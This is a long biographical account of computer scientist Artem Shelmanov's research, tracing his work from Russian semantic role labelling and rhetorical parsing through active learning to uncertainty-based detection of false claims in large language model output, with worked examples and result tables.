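# Artem Shelmanov's research career, from Russian text analysis to uncertainty in language models

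## Education and work on Russian text, to 2019

Artem Shelmanov is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with human language. He is a senior research scientist at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. On his personal web page, *Dr. Artem Shelmanov*, he says he leads a team there within Timothy Baldwin's research group. The team develops ways to measure how uncertain a language model is about its output, so that software can detect the model's false statements. Before 2019, he worked mainly on programs that recover the grammar and meaning of Russian sentences, largely for use in search.

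His posts, with dates from the speaker biography in MBZUAI's *Safety of Deploying NLP Models* (2024), are as follows.

| Years | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2018 | Federal Research Center "Computer Science and Control", Russian Academy of Sciences, Moscow | Doctorate in 2015, then senior research scientist |
| From 2018 | SAS Institute, a business software company | Team leader in text analytics |
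| 2019–2021 | Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech), Moscow | Postdoctoral researcher |
| 2021–2022 | AIRI, a non-profit AI research institute in Russia | Head of a research group |
| In post by May 2024 | MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi | Senior research scientist |

### Language models and their errors

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token. A token is the unit the model reads and writes, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks one and adds it to the text. No step checks the text against the facts, so LLMs sometimes produce hallucinations, which are false or invented statements presented as true. Readers have no obvious way to tell these statements from the rest of the text.

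Uncertainty quantification (UQ) means scoring a model's output by how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose someone asks for the birth year of a minor poet. The model might assign a probability of 30% to 1871, 25% to 1874 and the rest to various other years, then answer "1871" as plainly as it would give Shakespeare's birth year. The reader sees only the answer, but a UQ method can use the spread of probabilities to flag it as doubtful. In the 2024 talk that MBZUAI announced, Shelmanov discussed this approach alongside two others that had drawn more research effort: further training to align a model's behaviour, and checking the finished text for factual errors.

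### The doctorate and semantic parsing

Shelmanov's training predates these models. His doctoral thesis was on semantic-syntactic parsing for information retrieval, the field behind search engines. His entry in Math-Net.Ru, a Russian index of scientific publications, lists the degree as Candidate of Technical Sciences, the Russian counterpart of a PhD, with theoretical informatics as the speciality.

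Syntactic parsing recovers the grammar of a sentence: which noun is the subject of which verb, which phrase modifies which. Semantic parsing goes on to the meaning. The form of it that occupied Shelmanov for most of this period was semantic role labelling, which marks who did what to whom. Larionov, Shelmanov and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Role Labeling with Pretrained Language Models for Known and Unknown Predicates*, explain it with a textbook example:

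John [agent] broke the window [theme] with a rock [instrument].

The verb is the predicate, the phrases around it are its arguments, and each argument plays a role in the event. An argument can become the grammatical subject without changing its role. The window is the subject of "The window broke" and the object of "The rock broke the window", but in both sentences it is the thing that broke. The rock is the instrument, even though it is the subject of the second sentence.

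This is useful for search because matching words is a poor way to match meanings. "Which firms sued the bank?" and "Which firms did the bank sue?" share nearly all their words but reverse who sued whom. A search engine that stores roles along with words can return only the documents in which the bank has the correct role in the lawsuit. The need is greater in Russian, where case endings carry much of the information that English conveys by word order, and writers can rearrange a sentence fairly freely.

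Shelmanov wrote his early papers on the subject at the Institute for Systems Analysis in Moscow, later part of the Federal Research Center, with Ivan Smirnov, who remained a regular co-author. Smirnov and Shelmanov (2013) reviewed existing methods in *Semantic-syntactic analysis of natural languages. Part I*. In *Part II*, Smirnov, Shelmanov and colleagues (2014) described two working systems, a syntactic parser for Russian that they built with the MaltParser toolkit and a role labeller that used relational-situational analysis, a text search method that Smirnov and two other colleagues had published in 2010.

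The 2014 paper also compared two ways of combining grammatical parsing with role assignment. A program can parse the grammar first and then assign roles, in which case parsing mistakes carry over into the roles. Or it can do both at once, so that evidence about meaning can overrule a doubtful parse. Shelmanov, Kamenskaya and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic-Syntactic Analysis for Question Answering and Definition Extraction*, made the same comparison on two practical tasks, answering questions and finding definitions in scientific publications, and measured how much the semantic layer contributed to each.

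A shortage of labelled text held this work back. A program that learns to assign roles needs thousands of sentences in which a linguist has already marked them, and few existed for Russian. To get around this, Shelmanov and Smirnov built a parser in 2014 from a dictionary of predicates and hand-written rules, then used its output to train a statistical labeller. By 2017 there was better training data in FrameBank, a collection of Russian example sentences with predicates, arguments and roles marked by hand. Shelmanov and Devyatkin trained neural networks on it in *Semantic Role Labeling with Neural Networks for Texts in Russian*. However, they labelled only arguments and gave the networks hand-corrected grammatical information, which would not be available for raw text.

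### A full pipeline for Russian

The 2019 paper removed both limits. Larionov and colleagues describe their system as the first full pipeline for semantic role labelling of Russian. It takes raw text and outputs verbs with labelled arguments.

The pipeline has four steps. It first marks every verb, and some other verb forms, as predicates. Hand-written rules then use the sentence's grammatical tree to pick out each verb's arguments. The team used rules for this step because FrameBank leaves many arguments unlabelled, and a program trained on its sentences would learn to skip arguments it should find. The rules found 85% of the labelled arguments, and 74% of what they picked out matched a label. The 74% figure understates their quality because FrameBank often leaves phrases of time and place unmarked, and the evaluation counted these as errors when the rules picked them out.

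In the third step, a neural network estimates the probability of every role for each argument. The fourth step assigns the roles under the rule that each argument has one role and no role appears twice with the same verb. If p(i, j) is the network's probability that argument j has role i, and x(i, j) is 1 when the program makes that assignment and 0 when it does not, the program maximises the sum of x(i, j) · log p(i, j). In the sentence about the rock, the network might give "John" a probability of 0.9 for agent and 0.1 for instrument, and "rock" 0.6 for agent and 0.4 for instrument. Choosing the most likely role for each word separately would produce two agents. Under the rule, the program makes John the agent and the rock the instrument, because that assignment has a joint probability of 0.36, against 0.06 for the reverse.

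Coverage was the harder problem. After the team dropped rare verbs and rare roles, FrameBank supplied 52,751 examples with 44 roles, but for only 643 verbs. A verb's identity is one of the best clues to the roles around it, but a network that relies on that clue performs poorly on verbs outside the list. Larionov and colleagues therefore trained one network for "known" predicates (verbs that occur in the training data), which receives the verb itself as a feature, and another for "unknown" predicates, which lacks that feature and relies on the verb's embedding.

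An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words with similar uses have similar embeddings. If the training data includes "break" but not "shatter", the network can therefore treat "shatter" much like "break". The older tools word2vec and FastText assign each word one fixed embedding. ELMo and BERT, language models that were new in 2018, compute a word's embedding from the whole sentence, so it changes with context. The team tried all four, using both multilingual BERT and RuBERT, a version adapted to Russian.

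The F1 score, given here on a scale from 0 to 100, combines precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) with recall (the share of true labels the program found). Micro F1 pools all the examples, so frequent roles such as agent affect it most. Macro F1 averages the scores for each role, so a rare role counts as much as a common one.

| Embedding | Known verbs, micro F1 | Known verbs, macro F1 | Unknown verbs, micro F1 | Unknown verbs, macro F1 |
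|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 79.9 | 76.7 | 54.0 | 37.3 |
| FastText | 80.6 | 77.4 | 49.4 | 37.3 |
| ELMo | 83.4 | 79.9 | 55.5 | 37.6 |
| Multilingual BERT | 79.0 | 75.7 | 31.8 | 21.0 |
| RuBERT | 83.1 | 80.1 | 43.7 | 30.8 |

For known verbs, the newer embeddings brought a modest gain. ELMo and RuBERT both scored about three points above word2vec and at least six above a network with no embeddings (77.0 micro F1). For unknown verbs, only ELMo scored higher than word2vec, by 1.5 points in micro F1 and 0.3 in macro F1, and the macro F1 difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. RuBERT scored ten points below word2vec, and multilingual BERT more than twenty below. Larionov and colleagues conclude that embeddings from deep language models are superior for unknown verbs too, but these scores barely support that for ELMo and contradict it for the two BERT models.

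The low scores probably have more to do with how the team used BERT than with BERT itself. BERT splits words into pieces, and the team used only the first piece's embedding, without training BERT further on the task. They suggest this is why RuBERT did not outperform ELMo on known verbs. It would plausibly hurt more on unknown verbs, where the embedding is the main clue to the verb's meaning and the first piece of a Russian verb may be little more than a common prefix.

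The evidence for using two networks is much stronger. The known-verb network with ELMo scored 45.5 in micro F1 on unknown verbs, ten points below the network built for them. Yet even the better network got only a little over half of the arguments right, compared with more than four in five for known verbs. The program could learn a new verb only from more labelled text, and the paper ends with plans to expand the training data and improve results on text unlike that data.

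That shortage outlasted the pipeline, and *LLM for Semantic Role Labeling of Emotion Predicates in Russian* (Smirnov, Larionov and colleagues, 2025) still lists limited annotated resources among the main obstacles. The paper addresses this by including a few labelled examples in an LLM's instructions. Shelmanov had no part in that work, but his profile on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (*Artem Shelmanov*) connects him with the group behind the Russian-language model Vikhr.

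### How Russian texts hang together

Role labelling works within single sentences. In 2019 Shelmanov also worked on rhetorical parsing, which identifies the links between statements. The framework is Rhetorical Structure Theory, which divides a text into short units, roughly clauses, and joins them into a tree. In "The road flooded because the river rose", the first unit is the nucleus, which carries the main point, and the second is a satellite, which supports it by giving the cause.

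Shelmanov co-wrote *Towards the Data-driven System for Rhetorical Parsing of Russian Texts* (Chistova, Kobozeva and colleagues, 2019), which reported the first results from programs trained on Ru-RSTreebank, the first Russian collection annotated in this way. The collection was small, with 179 texts and about 203,000 tokens. Of the texts, 100 were research articles in linguistics and computer science, and the others were mostly news and popular science. The planned parser would split a text into units, predict which neighbouring units belong together, build the tree, decide which unit in each pair is the nucleus, and name the relation between them.

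For that last step, the best system reached a macro F1 of 54.67, averaged over the 11 of 17 relation types in the annotation scheme that had at least 320 examples each in the collection. Random guessing would score about 9 at most, so the program had clearly learned something. But it still made frequent mistakes, and the score covers only the naming of relations. A complete parser would also be affected by errors in the four earlier steps.

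The system combined two standard methods of the time, an ensemble of decision trees (CatBoost) and a linear classifier, and relied mostly on vocabulary. CatBoost kept 2,054 of 3,624 candidate features. The poster that Chistova and colleagues made for the paper shows that 1,941 of these concerned words, chiefly the presence of connectives such as "because of" or "in spite of" at the start or end of a unit. The same connectives were a common source of the system's mistakes. In a companion paper, *Classification Models for RST Discourse Parsing of Texts In Russian* (2019), Chistova, Shelmanov and colleagues tried neural networks and other combinations of models on the same collection.

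### Search engines and SAS

According to Shelmanov's MBZUAI biography, developers built his findings into several search engines for scientific literature and patents. The biography doesn't name the search engines or give figures, so it is unclear how much the parsing improved their results. This use fits the research closely, since the 2017 work on finding definitions used scientific publications.

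In 2018 he left full-time academic research for SAS Institute, where he led a text analytics group for the Commonwealth of Independent States, the association of former Soviet republics, and helped develop language-processing products for businesses. In 2019 he became a postdoctoral researcher at Skoltech. The rhetorical parsing paper from that June and the role labelling paper from September list his affiliations as Skoltech and the Federal Research Center. At Skoltech he began studying the shortage of labelled text directly, using active learning, in which a model selects the examples that people should label next.

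## Skoltech and AIRI, 2019–2022: active learning and uncertainty estimation

In active learning, a model selects the training examples expected to help it most, usually those whose labels it predicts with the least confidence. Shelmanov's work on labelling costs therefore depended on measuring uncertainty from the start. By 2021 he was also using these measurements to find a model's mistakes.

### The Skoltech laboratory

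While a postdoctoral researcher at Skoltech, Shelmanov helped set up a joint laboratory with the largest telecommunications company in the former Soviet states, according to MBZUAI. Skoltech identifies the company as MTS (Mobile TeleSystems), and MTS's *Partnership Projects* dates the opening to March 2020. At the laboratory, he guided research on active learning for information extraction, which pulls names, dates and other facts out of text. He also carried out several medical text projects with Philips. A paper he co-wrote in 2019 had already tried active learning on clinical and biomedical texts, where labelling is especially expensive because it takes qualified experts.

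Two colleagues from this period became regular co-authors. Skoltech's *Aleksander Panchenko* lists Alexander Panchenko as a full professor and head of its Natural Language Processing Laboratory. Maxim Panov has a doctorate in mathematical statistics and led a statistical machine learning group at Skoltech from 2018, according to MBZUAI's *Maxim Panov*. At the 2021 meeting of the European computational linguistics association (EACL), Shelmanov presented two papers written with Panchenko. Panov also co-wrote the one about uncertainty itself.

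### Active learning

Active learning runs in a loop:

1. People label a small random set of examples, and a program trains a model on it.
2. The model labels a large pool of new text, and a rule known as the query strategy scores each example.
3. Experts label the examples with the highest scores.
4. The program adds these to the training set, trains the model again and returns to step 2, until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

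In *Active Learning for Sequence Tagging with Deep Pre-trained Models and Bayesian Uncertainty* (2021), Shelmanov, Puzyrev and colleagues tested active learning on named entity recognition, which marks the names of people, places, organisations and so on. The simplest query strategy picks the sentences where the model's most likely labelling has the lowest probability, which favours long sentences. If a model is 90% sure of each word, its probability for a five-word sentence is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, but for a 20-word sentence it is 0.12. The team therefore used the average log-probability per word, which gives both sentences the same score.

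The team simulated expert labelling with two English collections that people had already labelled, CoNLL-2003 (about 204,000 training tokens) and OntoNotes 5.0 (about 1.09 million). Each trial began with the labels for a random 2% of the tokens. In each of 24 rounds, the program chose sentences containing about another 2%, and the team revealed their labels.

On CoNLL-2003, the best combination needed 20% of the labels to reach 99% of the score from training on all of them. On OntoNotes, it needed 16%. Random selection needed more than 44% and 46%, respectively, so active learning saved more than half of the labelling on CoNLL-2003 and about two-thirds on OntoNotes. However, these savings are measured in tokens, and a simulation can't show whether uncertain sentences take experts longer to label.

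Experts also have to wait while the model retrains between rounds. A round took 1,120 seconds with an older type of network, 150 with ELECTRA (a relative of BERT) and 88 with DistilBERT (a compressed copy of BERT). A small model could shorten the wait by choosing the training examples for a large one, but David Lowell and two colleagues had found in 2019 that examples chosen by one model may not suit another. When Shelmanov and colleagues had DistilBERT choose for ELECTRA, the advantage over random selection shrank considerably but did not disappear. When DistilBERT chose for BERT, the advantage did not shrink, probably because a compressed copy is uncertain about much the same sentences as the original.

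### Monte Carlo dropout

The probability that a network assigns to its answer is a poor guide when the network is confidently wrong. Monte Carlo dropout is another way to estimate uncertainty. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, so that the network does not come to rely on a few of them. Normally all the units are on when the network is in use. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed in 2016 that leaving dropout on and running the network several times on the same input gives an approximate measure of its uncertainty. Each run uses a slightly different network, and the measure is how much the outputs vary.

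Here is an invented example. A network reads the film review "I laughed, though not where I was meant to" five times with dropout on, and these are its probabilities that the review is positive:

| Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The average favours "positive", but two of the five runs favour "negative". If all five runs had returned 0.6, the average would be the same and there would be no disagreement at all. A score called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) separates the two cases:

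BALD = H(average probability) − average of H(probability in each run)

H is entropy, which for two classes ranges from 0 bits when one class is certain to 1 bit when both are equally likely. The five runs in the table give 0.97 − 0.52 = 0.45 bits, while five runs all at 0.6 would give 0 bits.

In the entity recognition experiments, Monte Carlo dropout with ten runs chose training examples about as well as the simple average log-probability, so the extra runs brought little benefit. The team suggests that the simple score already came close to the best result possible with that amount of data.

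It did better at finding errors. In *How Certain is Your Transformer?*, Shelmanov, Tsymbalov and colleagues (2021) trained ELECTRA on three tasks: judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, whether two sentences mean the same, and whether a sentence is grammatical. They then tested how well uncertainty scores picked out its wrong answers, using ROC AUC, the percentage chance that a random wrong answer has a higher score than a random right one. A result of 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. The table compares BALD scores from 20 runs with the plain probability, and gives the time ELECTRA took on the sentiment task's development set, which is labelled sentences kept out of training.

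| Method | Sentiment | Same meaning | Grammar | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probability, one run | 79.7 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 3.1 |
| Dropout in all layers | +5.2 | +7.5 | +2.8 | 65.5 |
| Dropout in last layer only | −5.0 | −5.6 | −3.9 | 3.2 |
| Diverse dropout in last layer | +0.7 | +2.1 | −2.0 | 3.3 |

The plain probability was already a fairly good guide. Dropout in all layers improved on it in every task but took about 20 times as long, which would be hard to justify in a product that answers users in real time. Restricting dropout to the last layer avoids nearly all of the extra time, since the rest of the network runs only once, but it scored worse than using no dropout.

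The "diverse" version in the bottom row was meant as a compromise. Ordinary dropout picks units at random, so many of the resulting networks behave alike. Shelmanov and colleagues instead used a determinantal point process, a sampling method that tends to pick units whose outputs are weakly correlated. With a different uncertainty score, the diverse version gained 3.2 points on sentiment for almost no extra time, but it never helped on grammar.

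### AIRI and cheaper ways to find errors

In 2021 Shelmanov helped establish AIRI. According to MBZUAI's biography, he led a group at AIRI on active learning and uncertainty until the end of 2022. Yet AIRI's *Annual report* for 2024 still lists him as a research group leader, for "Weakly Supervised NLP". He may have kept a secondary role, or the list may have been out of date. *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2023) gives his affiliation as MBZUAI alone, which fits the biography better but doesn't rule out a continuing link to AIRI.

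Artem Vazhentsev, the first author of that paper, was a student whom Shelmanov and Panchenko jointly supervised from 2021 to 2025. Vazhentsev, Gleb Kuzmin and Shelmanov jointly led the group's largest study of error detection, *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection* (2022). The study repeated the three classification tasks, added entity recognition, and proposed two methods that avoid running the whole network many times.

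One of them, DDPP, extends the 2021 diverse dropout method. It generates a pool of dropout patterns, then selects a varied set by either sampling for diversity again or keeping the patterns whose predictions differ most on out-of-domain text (text unlike the training data).

The other needs only a single run. Just before a network picks a class, it represents the text as a list of numbers, and texts of the same class tend to form a cluster. The method scores a new text by its distance from the nearest cluster:

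u(x) = min over classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here h is the text's list of numbers, μ_c is the centre of class c, and Σ describes how widely the training texts spread in each direction. This is the Mahalanobis distance, under which a step is longer in a direction where the training texts vary little. Other researchers had already used it to measure uncertainty. Vazhentsev and colleagues added spectral normalization, which divides a layer's weights by the most the layer can stretch any input. This is meant to keep unusual texts far from the clusters. They acknowledge that the mathematical guarantee behind this step does not hold in general for transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT and ELECTRA.

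The table gives their results for ELECTRA. Each figure reflects how many wrong answers the system accepts as it moves from its most certain answers to its least certain, so lower is better. A deep ensemble is a set of separately trained networks, which take a lot of computation to train and run.

| Method | Same meaning | Sentiment | Grammar | Entities, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probability | 22.3 | 17.9 | 49.5 | 6.1 |
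| Monte Carlo dropout, all layers | 14.4 | 14.0 | 43.0 | 6.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 13.0 | 12.1 | 43.7 | 4.2 |
| DDPP | 21.8 | 17.6 | 47.9 | 6.1 |
| Mahalanobis with normalization | 13.4 | 11.8 | 40.1 | 7.2 |

On the classification tasks, the distance method matched or beat methods that needed many times as much computation. On individual entity labels, it did worse than the plain probability, which only the ensemble clearly beat. DDPP barely improved on the plain probability in this comparison. With an added training penalty for confident mistakes, DDPP's figure for "same meaning" fell to about 15, but the penalty alone brought the plain probability down to 14.6, so most of the improvement came from the penalty.

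Uncertainty scores help decide which answers a person should check. On the "same meaning" task, the model was right 88.4% of the time. If people correct the 20% of answers that Monte Carlo dropout marks as most uncertain, accuracy rises to 96.0%. The distance method gives 95.2%, and plain probability gives about 94.7%. Checking a random 20% would give about 90.7%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having any reasonable uncertainty score, and the better methods improve on plain probability by at most 1.3 points. These figures assume that the checkers make no mistakes.

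### When uncertain examples are bad examples

In work for a 2022 conference, the group tried active learning on summarisation, where each label is a summary that someone has to write. Tsvigun, Lysenko and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning for Abstractive Text Summarization*, used emails with subject lines, WikiHow articles with headlines, and medical papers with abstracts. They added ten documents per round and repeated each experiment nine times. None of the uncertainty-based strategies beat random selection, and they often did worse.

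The reason seems to be that the documents with the highest uncertainty were often noisy. For example, a model would rightly be very uncertain how to summarise an email that consists of a pasted table under the subject line "FYI", but it would learn nothing useful from training on it. In entity recognition, an uncertain sentence is often a hard case with a clear answer, whereas in summarisation there may be no good answer to learn.

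Tsvigun and colleagues replaced uncertainty with a strategy called in-domain diversity sampling, which looks for documents that are typical of the collection but unlike those already labelled. It scores each document x as

λ · (average similarity to the unlabelled documents) − (1 − λ) · (average similarity to the labelled documents)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The first term keeps out oddities such as the pasted table, and the second avoids paying for near-duplicates. The program computes similarity from BERT embeddings, so it can do the heavy work before labelling starts and never has to retrain a model to choose the next batch. This strategy did beat random selection.

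In the same study, uncertainty still proved useful as a filter. The team had a trained model write summaries for the unlabelled documents, discarded those with the highest and lowest uncertainty scores, and added the rest to the training data. This improved results where the summaries were short.

Later work by others supports the warning about noise but is less favourable to the remedy. Giouroukis, Gidiotis and Tsoumakas (2025) report in *DUAL* that active learning for summarisation often does worse than random selection, whether it relies on uncertainty or diversity. Their method narrows the pool with the group's diversity strategy, then picks uncertain documents from what remains. *Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2026) also cites the 2022 result as evidence that uncertainty-based selection tends to pick noisy examples.

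### Two kinds of uncertainty

The summarisation result reflects the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, which the group addressed directly in 2023. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more training data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data and remains even with more data of the same kind. In the invented film review, the total uncertainty was 0.97 bits: 0.45 from disagreement between runs (epistemic) and 0.52 from uncertainty within each run (aleatoric). If every run had returned 0.6, all of the uncertainty would have been aleatoric.

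Distance from the training data captures only epistemic uncertainty. A comment can closely resemble thousands of training examples and still be hard to classify because people disagree about such comments. These cases are common in toxicity detection. Vazhentsev and Khamadeev explain in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification improved classification accuracy for ambiguous texts* that definitions of toxicity conflict and vary with the group that the sender or reader belongs to.

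The hybrid method of Vazhentsev and colleagues uses the distance score for epistemic uncertainty and the plain probability for aleatoric uncertainty. The two scores have different scales, so the method converts each to a rank. It ranks texts close to the training data by aleatoric uncertainty alone, with a higher rank for those near the boundary between classes. For texts far from the training data, it takes a weighted average of both ranks. The results below are for ELECTRA on five toxicity collections, and lower is again better.

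| Collection | Plain probability | Mahalanobis distance | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 27.2 | 11.8 | 11.3 |
| ToxiGen | 71.0 | 66.2 | 63.7 |
| Jigsaw | 112.1 | 101.0 | 95.1 |
| Twitter | 887.1 | 912.9 | 878.3 |
| Implicit Hate | 380.2 | 386.1 | 386.0 |

The hybrid did best on four of the five collections, though often by less than the variation between training runs. Its more dependable advantage is that it was never far behind the better of its two components, even though which one was better changed between collections. A moderation team that does not know whether unfamiliar or ambiguous comments will cause more errors can use the hybrid for reasonable protection against both, provided it has labelled data to set the method's thresholds and weights.

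All these error-detection methods score a choice among a few fixed labels, but LLMs write open-ended text. At MBZUAI, Shelmanov's team began collecting uncertainty methods for LLMs in a software library called LM-Polygraph.

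## MBZUAI, 2023–2024: finding false claims in generated text

Shelmanov probably joined MBZUAI in the first half of 2023, after he stopped leading his group at AIRI and before the hybrid uncertainty paper listed him at MBZUAI that July. He works in the research group of Timothy Baldwin, a professor of natural language processing who also holds a post at the University of Melbourne. Baldwin is chief scientist of LibrAI, an AI safety start-up, according to MBZUAI's *Timothy Baldwin*.

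Baldwin, Panchenko and Panov all co-wrote the three main uncertainty papers of this period. Panov was by then an assistant professor at MBZUAI. Preslav Nakov, who chairs MBZUAI's natural language processing department and had a background in automated fact-checking, co-wrote two of the papers.

### Why free text is harder to score

A classifier gives one probability for each label. For an LLM, the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities:

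P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

The product of an answer's token probabilities is a poor guide to truth, partly because an LLM can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia assigns 50% to "Canberra", 30% to "It's Canberra" and 20% to "The capital is Canberra". All of its probability is on the same city, but its most likely answer has a probability of only 50%. A second model, split evenly between "Canberra" and "Sydney", would also give its most likely answer 50%.

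Each token also depends on those before it. If a model gives a scientist the wrong birthplace, it may then assign high probability to a school in that town, because the school fits the error. Long answers usually mix true and false claims, and a single score can't show which are false.

### LM-Polygraph

By 2023 researchers had proposed many ways around these problems, but had tested them on different tasks with different measures. *LM-Polygraph* (Fadeeva, Vashurin and colleagues, 2023) collected 19 methods in a free Python library. The library also includes a script for comparing methods and a demo chat program that shows a confidence score with each answer.

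Some of the methods use token probabilities, which the LLM already computes as it writes, so they need almost no extra computation. The simplest is sequence probability, which subtracts the product above from 1. Perplexity averages over the tokens instead, as the group's earlier score for choosing sentences to label did.

Other methods have the LLM answer the same question several times and compare the answers. If ten answers all name Canberra, even in different words, uncertainty is low. Several of these methods compare meanings using natural language inference (NLI), in which a smaller network predicts whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. DegMat scores the similarity of every pair of answers and, in effect, subtracts the average from 1. These methods take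 several times as much computation, but DegMat needs only the finished text, so it works with online services that hide the model's probabilities.

The library also includes the distance methods from the AIRI period. These need examples of the model's training data, which LLM developers seldom release.

### Choosing which answers to withhold

Software can use these scores for selective generation, withholding the most uncertain answers or passing them to a person. Panov (2025), in *UQ for Generative Language Models*, gives an example where a threshold keeps 70% of answers and raises accuracy from 80% to 95%. However, by those figures, 13 or 14 of every 30 withheld answers would have been right.

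The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures how well a score picks out the bad answers. A program rejects answers one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and records the average quality of those that remain. It compares the area under this curve with the areas for a random order and a perfect one:

PRR = (area for the score − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order)

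In an invented example, two answers are right and two are wrong. A score ranks them, from most to least uncertain, as wrong, right, wrong, right. The table shows the share of right answers among those kept.

| Answers rejected | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, on average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| This score | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.67 |
| Perfect order | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.17 |

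With the sums used in place of the areas, PRR is 0.67 / 1.17, or 0.57. A PRR of 0 is the same as random rejection, 1 is perfect, and a negative value is worse than random.

The first results were modest. On one-sentence summaries of news articles, *LM-Polygraph* reports a PRR of 0.01 for sequence probability with one model and 0.12 with another, when it measures quality by word overlap with a reference summary. The team concluded that selective generation was far from solved.

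### The benchmark

A larger comparison followed in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024), which *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* published in 2025. It covers eleven tasks: four in question answering, two in translation, one in summarization, and fact-checking in four languages. The table shows PRR by answer length for two open models with 7 and 12 billion parameters, with all tasks except fact-checking combined.

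| Method | 1–2 characters | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| DegMat | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Hybrid method from AIRI | 0.63 | 0.40 | −0.03 | 0.10 |

For the shortest answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, sequence probability worked best and was among the methods that needed the least computation. Sampling methods did better on long answers, and DegMat was already ahead at 7 to 24 characters. SAR, which samples several answers and gives more weight to the words that carry the meaning, was the most consistent across all lengths. The group's own hybrid method, which had worked well for classifying toxic comments, was nearly useless on longer text.

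DegMat's lead on long answers may partly reflect how the team measured quality. The table uses AlignScore, a model that compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference, much as DegMat compares answers with each other. On translation, methods like DegMat clearly did best when quality was measured with AlignScore, but no method clearly did best with COMET, a measure designed for translation.

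Asking a model to assess its own answer worked less well. When the two open models judged whether their answers were true, their judgments were usually no better than random. Stated confidence was more useful on multiple-choice questions, especially with the stronger GPT-4o-mini.

The benchmark also covers how to present scores to users. In the library's introductory example, a model answers "Who is George Bush?" with an uncertainty of −6.86, a number that would mean nothing to most people. Vashurin and colleagues propose converting raw scores to a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects the average quality of past answers with similar scores. Their preferred version ranks answers in the same order as the raw scores, so it is easier to read and no less useful for finding errors.

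### Claim-conditioned probability

In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) score each claim in an answer separately. A single score for the whole answer is little help when, for example, two of the twenty claims in a biography are false. Shelmanov and Panov jointly supervised Ekaterina Fadeeva as a master's student.

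Their method, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), starts from the observation that a model can hesitate over a word for several reasons. It may be unsure which synonym to use, or whether to give a person's birthplace or birth year next. Neither says anything about truth. The hesitation that matters is between rival facts, such as two different birthplaces, and CCP tries to isolate it:

1. A language model (GPT-4 in the experiments) splits the text into short claims and matches each claim to the words that express it.
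2. For each word, the program takes the ten most likely words at that point, including the one the LLM wrote.
3. It puts each alternative into the claim in place of the original word, and an NLI model compares the two versions. An alternative can have the same meaning, contradict the original, or do neither, in which case it belongs to a different kind of claim.
4. The program computes a score for the word:

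CCP(word) = probability of the same meaning / (probability of the same meaning + probability of a contradiction)

5. It multiplies the scores of all the words in the claim and subtracts the result from 1, which gives the claim's uncertainty. Function words such as "the" and "in" count as 1.

Here is an invented example. An LLM writes that a chemist "was born in Oslo", and these were its options for the last word:

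| Word | Probability | Compared with "Oslo" |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 0.40 | Same meaning |
| Christiania (Oslo's former name) | 0.04 | Same meaning |
| Bergen | 0.07 | Contradiction |
| Stockholm | 0.04 | Contradiction |
| 1902 | 0.30 | Different kind of claim |
| 1903 | 0.15 | Different kind of claim |

CCP is 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.11) = 0.80. If the model gave the other words a probability of 1, the claim's uncertainty is 0.20. Suppose the LLM then adds that she "studied law", with probabilities of 0.50 for law, 0.30 for medicine and 0.20 for history. The alternatives are all rival facts, so CCP and the uncertainty are both 0.50. By plain probability, the birthplace is the more doubtful claim (0.40 against 0.50), but by CCP it is the degree subject, because most of the uncertainty over "Oslo" was about whether to give a place or a year.

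### The biography test

The team had seven LLMs write biographies of 100 well-known people per language. A program called FactScore checked the English claims against Wikipedia, and people checked the Arabic, Chinese and Russian ones. The table gives ROC AUC scores (50 is again guesswork) for CCP and for the best of four other methods: sequence probability, perplexity, entropy and asking the model.

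| LLM | Language | CCP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | English | 66 | 60 |
| Vicuna 13B | English | 66 | 61 |
| Jais 13B | English | 71 | 64 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | English | 58 | 54 |
| Yi 6B | Chinese | 64 | 63 |
| Jais 13B | Arabic | 66 | 61 |
| GPT-4 | Arabic | 56 | 55 |
| Vikhr 7B | Russian | 68 | 63 |

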